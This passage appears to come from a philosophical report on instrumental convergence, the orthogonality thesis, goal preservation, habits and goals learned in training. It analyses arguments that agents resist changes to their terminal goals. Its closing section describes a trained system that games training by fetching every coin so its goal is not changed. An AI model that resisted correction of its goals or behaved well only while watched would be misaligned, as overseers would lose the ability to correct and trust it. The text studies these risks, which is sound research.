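By contrast, Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It could make them and then use more and more resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Gallow's milk carrier does give something up, because it cares about time. So even a modest goal can lead an agent to gather resources without limit or not at all, depending on what else it cares about.

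Gallow then supposes that somebody picks an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, and asks whether the agent is more likely to choose some actions than others. If n actions are available, he counts any action with a probability above 1/n as convergent in a weak sense. He finds that the agent tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by contrast, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He also proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each one over the other.

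Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more favourable answer for power, which he defines by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. He also assumes a random utility function. The method of drawing it must treat all outcomes alike and exclude no range of utilities, and it must have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He proves results about three ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

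- It offers every lottery that the other one does, and some more. A random agent is then more likely to choose it than the other, but not certain to.
- It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction. A random agent then chooses it with probability 1, and will even run a small enough risk to get it.
- It would offer every lottery that the other does, and some more, if we relabelled the outcomes. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose it, but may not be more likely.

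Tarsney's example for the third case has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and another with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down seems to confer more power, because it offers the "up" lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, plus an extra one. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second. These preferences are equally likely, so agents are as likely to go up as down. The extra lottery attracts only agents that would have gone down without it.

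Tarsney's first result supports a version of Bostrom's claim about survival. If a surviving agent could always do nothing, and doing nothing had the same outcome as being destroyed, then any outcome of destruction would also be available to an agent that survives. Free information is similar, because an agent can ignore what it learns. But Tarsney admits that one real option rarely makes available every outcome of another, since most actions rule out some outcomes that other actions would allow.

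The choice between taking 3 units of material now and waiting for 10 shows how easily this happens. If only the final number of paperclips and stamps matters, and the agent can throw material away, waiting allows every outcome that taking the 3 units does. If an outcome also includes when the agent makes things, then making three paperclips in the first period is an outcome it can reach only by taking the 3 units. Each option then allows outcomes that the other doesn't, and a randomly drawn goal could favor early paperclips.

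Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney proves that agents favour the more powerful of two options when it leaves open everything the other does. Gallow stresses that this condition usually fails, because gaining power usually means giving something else up. Tarsney also shows that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so we often can't predict what an agent will do from knowing that power is a convergent goal. He thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is more useful for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so it would have every lottery over outcomes available and no alternative could offer more.

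*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for expecting power-seeking machines to disempower humanity depends on a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that neither the leading informal defence nor the existing theorems establish it. That seems right about the results described here, because being somewhat more likely to choose the more powerful of two nested options is a much weaker tendency than seeking power over humanity in realistic conditions.

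Nobody builds an agent by picking its goals at random. Gallow mentions that a machine trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. If we know something about an agent's goal, we can ask directly which option serves that goal. As Arbital remarks, cutting down a particular oak tree for its wood might serve most other goals, but that is irrelevant if the tree is precious to you.

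## Would an agent that expects its goal to change stop serving the present one?

An agent may expect to want something different by the time its actions have their effects. A student who suspects she will lose interest in law might choose a broader degree to keep other careers open. If a clever enough agent always prepared for other goals in this way, its present terminal goal might make no difference to what it did. Lučiūnas has argued roughly this on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and presents it as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis.

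### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any terminal goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill to cure diseases or count grains of sand.

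If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would realise that making paperclips is pointless and turn to art or human happiness instead. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates this to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. Bostrom thinks Hume's view would support the thesis but isn't necessary for it. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

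Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He can foresee what he will care about on Tuesday, but that future concern doesn't matter to him now.

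The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that an agent may not count as having a goal at all unless the goal is integrated with how it makes decisions. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, so an intelligent machine with a particular goal may still be hard to build.

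### Lučiūnas's argument

In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* and *Alignment is not intelligent*, Lučiūnas argues roughly as follows:

1. The future is unpredictable, so an agent can't be certain that its terminal goal will stay the same.
2. Intelligence is the ability to pick actions that lead to better outcomes, and the right standard for an outcome is the goal the agent will have when the outcome arrives.
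3. An agent that ignores a possible change in its goal is therefore not fully intelligent.
4. Pursuing the present goal leads to good results in one future, while preparing for every goal leads to good results in many.
5. The way to prepare for every goal is to seek power, because more power always means more options.
6. So a fully intelligent agent will seek power, whatever its present goal is.

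If this is right, replacing the agent's present goal with another would not change what it does. Lučiūnas also argues that an agent can't both be intelligent and really follow its terminal goal, because an intelligent agent would take into account the risk that its goal will change, and an agent that does so isn't really following that goal.

He thinks the argument works even for a mind that has no goal yet, since it might acquire one later and should keep its options open. He tried this on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude asked why a mind without goals would care about preferences it might have in future, but it later declared itself convinced. (As a commenter remarked, people can talk language models into a lot of things. Another pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and not about minds without goals.)

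Lučiūnas answered Claude's question by saying that this concern for the future is indeed like a goal, but arises from uncertainty. Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to be enough, because a mind that is unsure whether it will want cups or paperclips has no reason to prepare for either unless it already cares whether its later wants are satisfied.

### The cup maker and the paperclip factory

Lučiūnas's main example is an agent whose terminal goal is to make cups. It knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to making paperclips. The only action it can take is to start a paperclip factory. He thinks the intelligent choice is to start it immediately, because the agent knows that it will soon want as many paperclips as possible.

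One commenter replied that the agent wouldn't care. Suppose it will have made 100 cups by New Year whenever it starts the factory. It judges its options by cups, so it is indifferent between starting now and starting later. If starting now would reduce the total to 95, perhaps because the factory uses some of the electricity, the agent refuses. If waste heat from the factory would help dry the clay and raise the total to 101, the agent starts immediately. The number of paperclips doesn't affect any of these choices.

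Lučiūnas objects that the cup maker has nothing against paperclips and will be better off if it already has some when its goal changes. Both points are true, and they might persuade an agent that uses its expected future goal to break ties. Such an agent would start the factory early, but only if that didn't mean making even one fewer cup. Its present goal would still determine every choice that affected the number of cups.

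An agent would give up five cups for the sake of later paperclips only if it already wanted something besides cups. Commenters suggested two possibilities:

- It has a single goal that never changes, "cups until 2025 and paperclips after that". One commenter compared this to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue afterwards.
- It wants to make whatever it is told to make, and it has received a production schedule.

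Either agent would have the factory ready in time. If starting early means five fewer cups but 50 more paperclips, and the agent values each item equally, starting now leaves it 45 items better off. It prepares to make paperclips because of a terminal goal it already has.

Lučiūnas asks how a single goal could cover an unpredictable future, in which "grue" might turn out to mean red. An agent that wants to follow orders can weight each possible order by its probability, as the walker with the umbrella does with the weather. It may then prepare for several orders at once because it wants to follow them, but an agent that wants only cups doesn't have that reason to prepare.

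A commenter made the same point by describing a program that evaluates every option, picks the one that leads to the most cups, and breaks ties at random. If someone is going to replace its code at midnight, the number of cups it predicts doesn't change, so neither does its choice. The commenter suspected that Lučiūnas was imagining a different program, one that maximises a variable called "utility", whatever that variable measures.

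Lučiūnas replied that a smarter agent wouldn't follow the cup program, because it would notice that other things might be much more important than cups. But the cup maker judges importance by its goal of making cups. The commenter thought Lučiūnas was attributing a human trait to a machine, and saw no reason why an intelligent system must examine its own algorithm and find it wrong.

### Preparing for later wants in ordinary life

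People often prepare for what they will want later, so Lučiūnas's view is more plausible than the cup example alone suggests. One commenter tried to explain this with two cases.

If you hate chocolate but know that you will love it from tomorrow, it makes sense to start collecting it today. The commenter thinks this is because your goal on both days is to enjoy yourself, and only the means to that goal will change.

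Suppose you like helping people, but a genetic disorder gives you a 1% risk of becoming a violent psychopath who will want to torture them. You would avoid recording where they live, because that information could help you hurt them later, and you might warn them to be careful if you ever contacted them again. You can foresee the later goal just as well as in the chocolate case, but here your present goal gives you a reason to work against it.

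Lučiūnas accepted that it would be reasonable to try to stop yourself, but thought you should also order torture equipment in case you failed. This is consistent with his second premise, but most people would presumably take it as a reason to reject that premise.

He also gave two examples of his own. A passenger who can check in a bag for free should accept even if she has no use for it now, since her plans might change. A wanderer who finds a mysterious object might carry it for a while to find out what it does. If the object has a 20% chance of being worth 10 and the burden of carrying it is worth −1, picking it up has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. These are good reasons to keep options open, but they don't require any change of terminal goal, because the passenger and the wanderer are uncertain about what will serve the goals they already have.

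Lučiūnas says that the same reasoning applies to terminal goals, because something might be valuable although "your utility function does not know it yet". This has some merit for people, since Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what those values are. Someone who wants to live well but isn't sure what that involves has good reason to experiment and to avoid irreversible choices. But she does this in order to live well, so her present goal still guides her. The cup maker has no such doubt about whether it wants cups.

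### A tool or cash

We can calculate how much depends on the second premise. Suppose an agent can spend its savings on a tool or keep them as cash. The tool is worth 10 under the agent's present goal and 0 under any other. Cash is worth 7 under every goal. The agent's goal will change with probability p before it can use either.

If we judge the result by whichever goal the agent ends up with, the tool is worth 10(1 − p) and cash is worth 7(1 − p) + 7p = 7, so cash is better when p is greater than 0.3. If we judge it by the present goal alone, the tool is still worth 10(1 − p), but cash is worth only 7(1 − p), because after a change the agent would spend it on something that has no value under the present goal.

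| Chance of change | Tool, by either standard | Cash, by the goal then held | Cash, by the present goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 0.7 |

Judged by the present goal, the tool is the better option at every p below 1. The risk of change reduces the value of both options by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

An agent that judges by its present goal may still respond to the risk in other ways. Suppose it could also buy an automatic machine that is worth 6 under the present goal and keeps working even if the agent loses interest. The machine is better than the tool when 6 > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.4. In that case the agent prepares for the change by buying the machine, so that its present goal will still be served afterwards.

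Lučiūnas's standard also doesn't always favour keeping options open. Suppose the agent might acquire only one other goal, and a second tool is worth 10 under that goal and 0 under the present one. Judged by the goal the agent will hold later, the second tool is worth 10p, so it beats cash when p is above 0.7. The cup maker would be in this position because it knows exactly what it will want. Cash is the best choice only when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

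At p = 0.5, an agent with this standard takes the cash whichever of the two goals it starts with, so having its present goal rather than the other makes no difference to the choice, which is what Lučiūnas predicted. But the agent's desire to satisfy whichever goal it will have does influence the choice. If it wanted only to serve its present goal, it would buy the tool.

The standard has a stranger consequence if the agent can choose its next goal. Let V₀ be what the agent values now, Vₜ what it will value at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that judges by its present goal maximises the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ), while one that follows Lučiūnas maximises the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ). In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter observed that the second kind of agent would want to change itself immediately to make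 its goals very easy to achieve. If it could adopt the goal of doing nothing, it could satisfy that goal perfectly forever. It would then have no use for power, so premise 2 can count against the conclusion Lučiūnas draws from it.

### Preference for flexibility

In 1979, the economist David Kreps published a theory of agents who value keeping their options open. His agents rank menus, sets of options from which they will choose later. For example, someone booking a restaurant for tomorrow might be indifferent between one that serves only fish and one that serves only meat, but prefer one that serves both. If she had a single fixed ranking of dishes, a menu would be only as good as its best dish, so the restaurant that serves both could be no better than the better of the other two.

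Kreps assumed that the ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and that it meets two further conditions:

- Adding options never makes a menu worse.
- If adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't improve that one either.

He proved that, with finitely many options, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it has the form

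V(M) = Σ max U(x, s),

where M is the menu, the sum runs over a set of possible future tastes s, and the maximum is over the options x in M. Suppose the diner will be in one of two moods. In the first, fish is worth 6 and meat 2, and in the second these numbers are reversed. Each of the restaurants that serve one dish is then worth 6 + 2 = 8, and the one that serves both is worth 6 + 6 = 12. The numbers already include the probability of each mood, which her ranking doesn't reveal, for the same reason as in the umbrella case.

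Cash is like a menu with both dishes, because the agent can decide later how to spend it. Kreps's theory therefore allows a consistent agent to choose cash over the tool. But Kreps assumed that larger menus are never worse, and he didn't derive a preference for them from intelligence. An agent that gives no weight to the tastes it would have after a change of goal also meets his conditions, and it gains nothing from options that only those tastes would favour.

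The person at risk of becoming a psychopath violates the first condition. She prefers not to have her friends' addresses, because having them would give her later self more options. This does not seem unintelligent. She is right to want fewer options if she expects someone with bad goals to choose among them, even if that person will be her.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

If an agent judges the future by its present goal, it will usually have a reason to keep that goal. Omohundro included goal preservation among his basic drives. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, he started from microeconomic theory and not from speculation about machine psychology, and nobody would have to program the drives in deliberately. The argument for goal preservation is short:

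1. An agent is more likely to act for its present goal later if it still has that goal.
2. Losing the goal would therefore make the goal less likely to succeed.
3. So the present goal gives the agent a reason to prevent the loss.

In the last example, suppose p is 0.3 and the agent buys the tool, which is worth 7 in expectation. If it could pay 2 to lock its goal in place, it would be sure to use the tool, and its total would be 10 − 2 = 8. It should pay up to 3 for the lock, or up to 10p in general.

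Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity. It applies only to terminal goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns more. He thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy continues to pursue its goal.

An agent seems to have a reason to resist a change to its terminal goal if that goal extends beyond the date of the change, even if the goal doesn't explicitly include preventing it. A commenter on Lučiūnas's posts disagreed, claiming that an agent would resist only if its goal did include this. But an agent that wants as many cups as possible over the next ten years will make fewer if it switches to paperclips in January, so it has a reason to resist the switch. It would have no such reason if it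 wanted only cups made before New Year.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own terminal goal:

- Other agents may refuse to make deals with it unless they can see that it values keeping its promises for their own sake.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It may want to have certain values, such as compassion.
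- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is worth. For instance, if storing a clause costs 1 and there is a 1% chance that it will make a difference of 20, deleting the clause saves 0.8 on average.

In all of these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves what it wants now. Bostrom's example of prospective parents is less clear. They may expect to value their child for its own sake even though they don't particularly like children yet. Perhaps they already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or they want the experience of being parents and accept the change in their values as part of it.

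### The timing objection

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is about adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is about choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he must press a certain button to do so. If he intends to press it, his means fit his end, even if nobody could have a good reason for that end.

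Arguments for instrumental convergence are supposed to apply to agents with almost any goal, so they have to rely on means-rationality alone. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that gives up its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she stops. According to Southan and colleagues, she wasn't irrational on either day, because she was working towards her goal on the first and no longer had it on the second.

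To assess this, we need to know exactly what means-rationality requires. Philosophers have proposed two formulations:

- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

The two formulations look almost the same, but only under the wide-scope one can you comply by giving up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope formulation requires him to intend the killing. Under the wide-scope one, he can instead give up his intention to stay in power or revise his belief. If he could do neither,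 he could comply only by intending to kill the rival.

Someone can satisfy the wide-scope formulation by dropping a goal outright. If Marian gives up on the blue wall in the middle of the first day, she no longer intends an end without intending the necessary means. But in the example she keeps the goal until night. Throughout the first day, she intends to finish the wall, knows she must press the button to do so, and doesn't intend to press it. This appears to violate both formulations.

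Southan and colleagues call a similar complaint the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of a means you will need later. For example, Marian would be irrational to throw away her only brush on the first evening. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Without the brush, she would fail at a goal she still has. If she loses the goal instead, the wall stays unpainted, but by then painting it is no longer her goal.

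A critic on LessWrong replied that it is irrational not to take a means you know to be necessary for something you want, but not irrational merely to fail to achieve a goal, since people often fail through bad luck. Marian is irrational in this way when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one. This account of her case seems better because it explains what is wrong with throwing away the brush without needing an exception for the button.

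The claim that Marian is not irrational at any time may also matter less than it appears. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A man who wants to write a book may have a reasonable excuse for each day off, and still be irrational if he takes every day off for ten years. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days as a whole even if she isn't irrational on either day.

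### What kind of goal the agent has

Other critics thought the paper applied only to myopic agents, which look no further than the next step. Suppose two actions each make 10 paperclips today, but one of them also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that counts only today's paperclips is indifferent between them. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make, and could make 10 a day for ten days, would count 100 for keeping the goal and 10 for changing it.

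Southan answered that myopia was irrelevant, and that the real disagreement was about what it means to have a goal. His example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake when someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. A commenter considered this a failure to achieve her goal, because Ronya had wanted to eat cake every time she was offered it. Southan disagreed, because eating cake was no longer her goal by Tuesday.

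Each answer makes sense for some desires. A thirsty man wants water only while he is thirsty, so a pill that removed his thirst might suit him as well as a drink, if he wasn't dehydrated. A father who wants his children to be safe wouldn't take a pill that made him stop caring about them, because he wants them to be safe whether or not he will care later. Southan's argument works for goals that resemble thirst, but not for goals like the father's.

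One critic in the discussion thought AI systems would probably care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Southan replied that a machine very different from us might have terminal goals without caring about them in this way. Another critic doubted that something could be a goal without a desire behind it. If you tell your boss your goal is to finish a report but have no desire to finish it, you are more or less lying.

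Southan conceded in these exchanges that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational. He said the paper's claim was only that an agent that abandoned its goal wouldn't be irrational in its choice of means, not that machines would do so. He also found it plausible that AI systems will have goals they want to protect, but this would be a fact about those particular goals, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any intelligent agent.

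Even if Southan and colleagues are right, Marian's goal influences what she does for as long as she has it. On the first day she is painting the wall blue, and if she had wanted it green she would have bought different paint. We could find out more about her goal by requiring her to give something up to press the button, such as an hour of painting time. If she wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she will want tomorrow, she will give up the hour as long as she can still finish the wall. If she wants it to be blue only while she has the goal, she has no reason to do so.

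## Can training, habit or selection put another aim in place of the nominal goal?

People sometimes lose a goal and keep doing what they did for its sake, unlike Marian, who stopped painting when she lost her goal overnight. For example, a man might save for a house, buy it, and want nothing else that costs money, yet still be unable to bear spending. He once saved because he wanted a house, but his saving no longer depends on that wish.

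### Money and virtue

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he gives the example of money, which he considers no more desirable in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want money for what it buys, but some come to want it for itself because they associate it with so many other things they want. Their desire to have money is then often stronger than their desire to use it, and it may keep growing while their desires for what it can buy fade. Mill thought people can come to love virtue in the same way, after first valuing it mainly as a protection from pain.

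A miser saves because he loves money. If he lost his remaining wish for the things money buys, he would go on saving, so that wish no longer influences his saving. If he came to love rare stamps instead of money, he would empty his bank account to buy them.

Mill nevertheless maintained that people desire nothing except happiness. He said the miser's money has become part of his happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. In *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a glaring contradiction, because if people want money for itself, then pleasure isn't the only thing they want. Our test can't settle this. Mill thinks that desiring something and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same psychological fact. If Mill is right, nobody could remove the miser's pleasure in money without removing his desire for it, so his happiness isn't a separate cause of his saving that we could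 change on its own.

Mill also describes a more complete break between action and desire, in which people act without wanting the result. The will to do something originally comes from a desire, but habit can sustain it after the pleasure has faded. This is how someone with a harmful habit may act against what he would prefer on reflection, and how someone of settled virtue does right without thinking about pleasure.

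He wants people to acquire the second kind of habit, because pleasure and pain are too unreliable to keep anyone's conduct steady. A parent who cares about the general happiness therefore has a reason to raise a child who will keep promises without first asking whether they make anyone happier. The parent's goal explains why the child acquired the habit, but the grown child would go on keeping promises even if the parent gave up that goal.

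### Functional autonomy

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, introduced this kind of detachment to psychology under the name "functional autonomy". Many psychologists at the time traced every adult motive to a few instincts or infant needs. William McDougall, for instance, thought that a mother's love and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac drew their energy from the same parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives have early origins but denied that those origins sustain them, just as a seed doesn't feed the full-grown tree that came from it.

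One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, and he still longs for the sea. He still wants a living, but he has one whether or not he sails. Ward and colleagues later proposed a test in which we secure an outcome in advance and see whether the agent still acts. By that test, earning a living is not why he would sail today.

Another example is a mother who didn't want her son. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps hopes for support in old age. Through looking after him, she comes to love him. Years later, he is a criminal who drains her savings, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer requires her to help. She stands by him even though each of her original reasons is gone or now favours abandoning him.

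Allport also collected experimental evidence:

- Rats that learned a task when hungry often performed it after eating their fill.
- Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one.
- An experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears very often, although a microscope showed no irritation.
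- Factory workers who sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace when the incentive ended.
- People whom an experimenter interrupted in a trivial task went back to it, even in the face of opposition.

Allport wanted to show that new motives can form, but these results establish only that behaviour can outlast its original cause. He also mentions a mollusc that burrows in time with the tides and keeps the rhythm for days in a laboratory without tides, but this is no reason to think the mollusc has come to value burrowing. The mother is a better example of a new motive, because she would presumably find new ways to help her son if the old ones failed. However, that example comes from everyday observation, not from an experiment.

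McDougall had already objected that if a means can turn into a motive, the skills we practise most should motivate us most, yet nobody goes for a walk just because they have perfected walking. (Some people do like walks, as Allport points out, but not because they are unusually good at walking.) Allport changed his theory in response, proposing that only unfinished skills and interests motivate people. A learner driver is eager to master driving, but once he has mastered it he drives to get somewhere. Science, art and love are never finished, so they can occupy someone for life.

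The amendment answers McDougall but fits some of the evidence badly. A rat that keeps taking the long route has already learned it, and an animal cleaning a healthy ear has nothing left to complete.

Connelly (1973), in *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory*, follows the later revisions Allport made after criticism from the philosopher Peter Bertocci and the psychologist Cyril Burt. Allport eventually distinguished two kinds of autonomy. In perseverative autonomy, a mechanism keeps running for a while after its original motive has gone, as in addiction, routine and the experiments on rats. In propriate autonomy, an interest or value becomes part of a person's self-image and affects what they notice, remember and think about.

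Allport admitted that no simple test can establish whether an adult's motive still rests on a bodily drive or a childhood fixation, and that a motive may be autonomous to some degree. He advised taking motives at face value until someone proves that something else lies behind them. This is a sensible default, though it relies on people knowing what their motives are. It also doesn't explain how a motive becomes autonomous. Allport attributed functional autonomy to the purposive nature of human beings, which comes close to restating the claim.

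### Telling a habit from a new aim

Psychologists have since developed a more direct test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes the usual procedure:

1. An animal learns to perform an action, such as pressing a lever, for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a toxin.
3. The animal gets access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

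Withholding the food in the last step matters because an animal that received it would learn from the test itself that pressing now leads to something bad. Without the food, the animal's beliefs about the lever stay the same, at least at first, and only its attitude to the food has changed. This is close to replacing a goal while holding everything else fixed. If the animal still presses as much as before, the food's current value isn't driving the pressing.

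Many animals pass into this state after long training, but the same review reports that many studies found no habit even after extensive practice. In people, habits have been harder to produce in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce them by extra training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found that repetition didn't make people less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value, although it did make their responses feel more automatic to them. Perhaps habits need weeks or months of practice, so a few laboratory sessions may be poor evidence about somebody who has taken the same route to work for ten years.

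The test can also indicate a habit where there is none. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the experimenter doesn't make the outcome unattractive enough, an action that still serves a goal will look like a habit. Someone who has just eaten a large bag of crisps may reach for another because he would still like one. The same doubt applies to the well-fed rats in Allport's list, because eating their fill may not have made the food worthless to them.

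An animal that passes the test out of habit also doesn't necessarily have another aim. If the miser's bank closes, he looks for another bank or some other way of keeping his money, because he wants money. An animal acting purely from habit goes on pressing the lever. The original goal has lost its influence in both cases, but only the miser has a new goal that he would pursue in new circumstances. We can tell the two cases apart by changing how the supposed new aim is achieved, as the experimenter did with the rat and the bell.

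### Fitness and appetite

Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky points out that we still like them, even though excess calories now harm many of us. Someone whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would never eat a biscuit unless they were starving. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as carrying out adaptations rather than maximising fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes).

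LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if taste aimed at fitness, people who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. But our tastes have stayed much the same, even though changes in the food supply have changed which foods are good for us.

Yudkowsky compares taste buds with a screwdriver. A screwdriver exists partly because a designer imagined it turning screws, but that purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the tool. A Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, and a child who finds it may use it as a chisel. Taste buds didn't even have a designer. One ancestor who liked sugar ate an apple and had children, then another did, and after thousands of generations everyone had the gene for liking sugar.

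Fitness explains why we like sweet food, but it isn't our aim when we eat it. It is a nominal goal that an observer assigns to us because of our evolutionary history. Evolution has no goals, and few people have ever wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible, so strictly speaking, nobody's goal has lost its influence.

People don't merely run through fixed responses. Even a chess program, which only executes instructions, reaches checkmate from positions its programmers never saw. *Willpower, Human and Machine* similarly distinguishes simple organisms, which inherited particular behaviours such as growing towards light, from more complicated ones, which inherited drives such as hunger and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. No gene codes for taking cheese out of the fridge. If somebody moves the cheese to the cellar, a hungry man will go there instead, so his hunger guides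 what he does in a way that fitness doesn't.

### Objectives learned in training

A neural network may also end up with a different aim from the one it was trained for. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training adjusts a network to score better on some measure, which they call the base objective. This usually produces a network that simply behaves well on the training tasks, but it might produce one that searches through possible plans and picks those that do best by some internal standard, which they call the mesa-objective.

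The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, because training selects the network for its score, and any internal standard that leads to a high score will do. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish a behavioural objective, which is what the network appears to pursue. In this report's terms, the behavioural objective is a fitted utility function, and the mesa-objective is an encoded goal that the network uses in choosing. The base objective belongs to the training process and may not match what the designers wanted.

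The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, the source of the CoinRun example in the discussion of intention. They trained the program on about 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin away from the right-hand end, the program still jumped over pits and avoided enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin, apparently pursuing the wrong goal. This happened much less often when the researchers had also moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels.

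Another of their games more closely resembles the miser's case. The program earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the program went on collecting keys it had no use for.

In both games, the designers' choice of reward strongly influenced how the program came to behave. If they had rewarded it for reaching the left-hand end, it would have learned to run left. But changing their minds afterwards would have made no difference without further training. The networks were also small and the games simple, and the experiments don't show that anything inside the networks represented "the end of the level" as a goal. A learned tendency to run right would produce much the same behaviour.

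### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

Training on behaviour can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one program has the goal of getting a coin and another has the goal of reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both get the same average score. Which goal training produces then depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

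Now suppose that the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the levels, and that the second program misses it in all of those levels. Its average is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, slightly lower than the first program's, so training can favor the first program. This is presumably why moving a few coins helped so much.

More varied training doesn't solve the problem for every goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that understands it is in training and wants something else, such as paperclips after its release. If it expects a low score to lead to changes in its goal, it has a reason to fetch every coin, wherever the coin is. Its record would be identical to that of a program that just likes coins. Its real goal still influences it throughout, since a similar system that cared about nothing after the current level would have no reason to protect its score. But its behavior would visibly differ from the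 other program's only once it believed that its score had stopped mattering.

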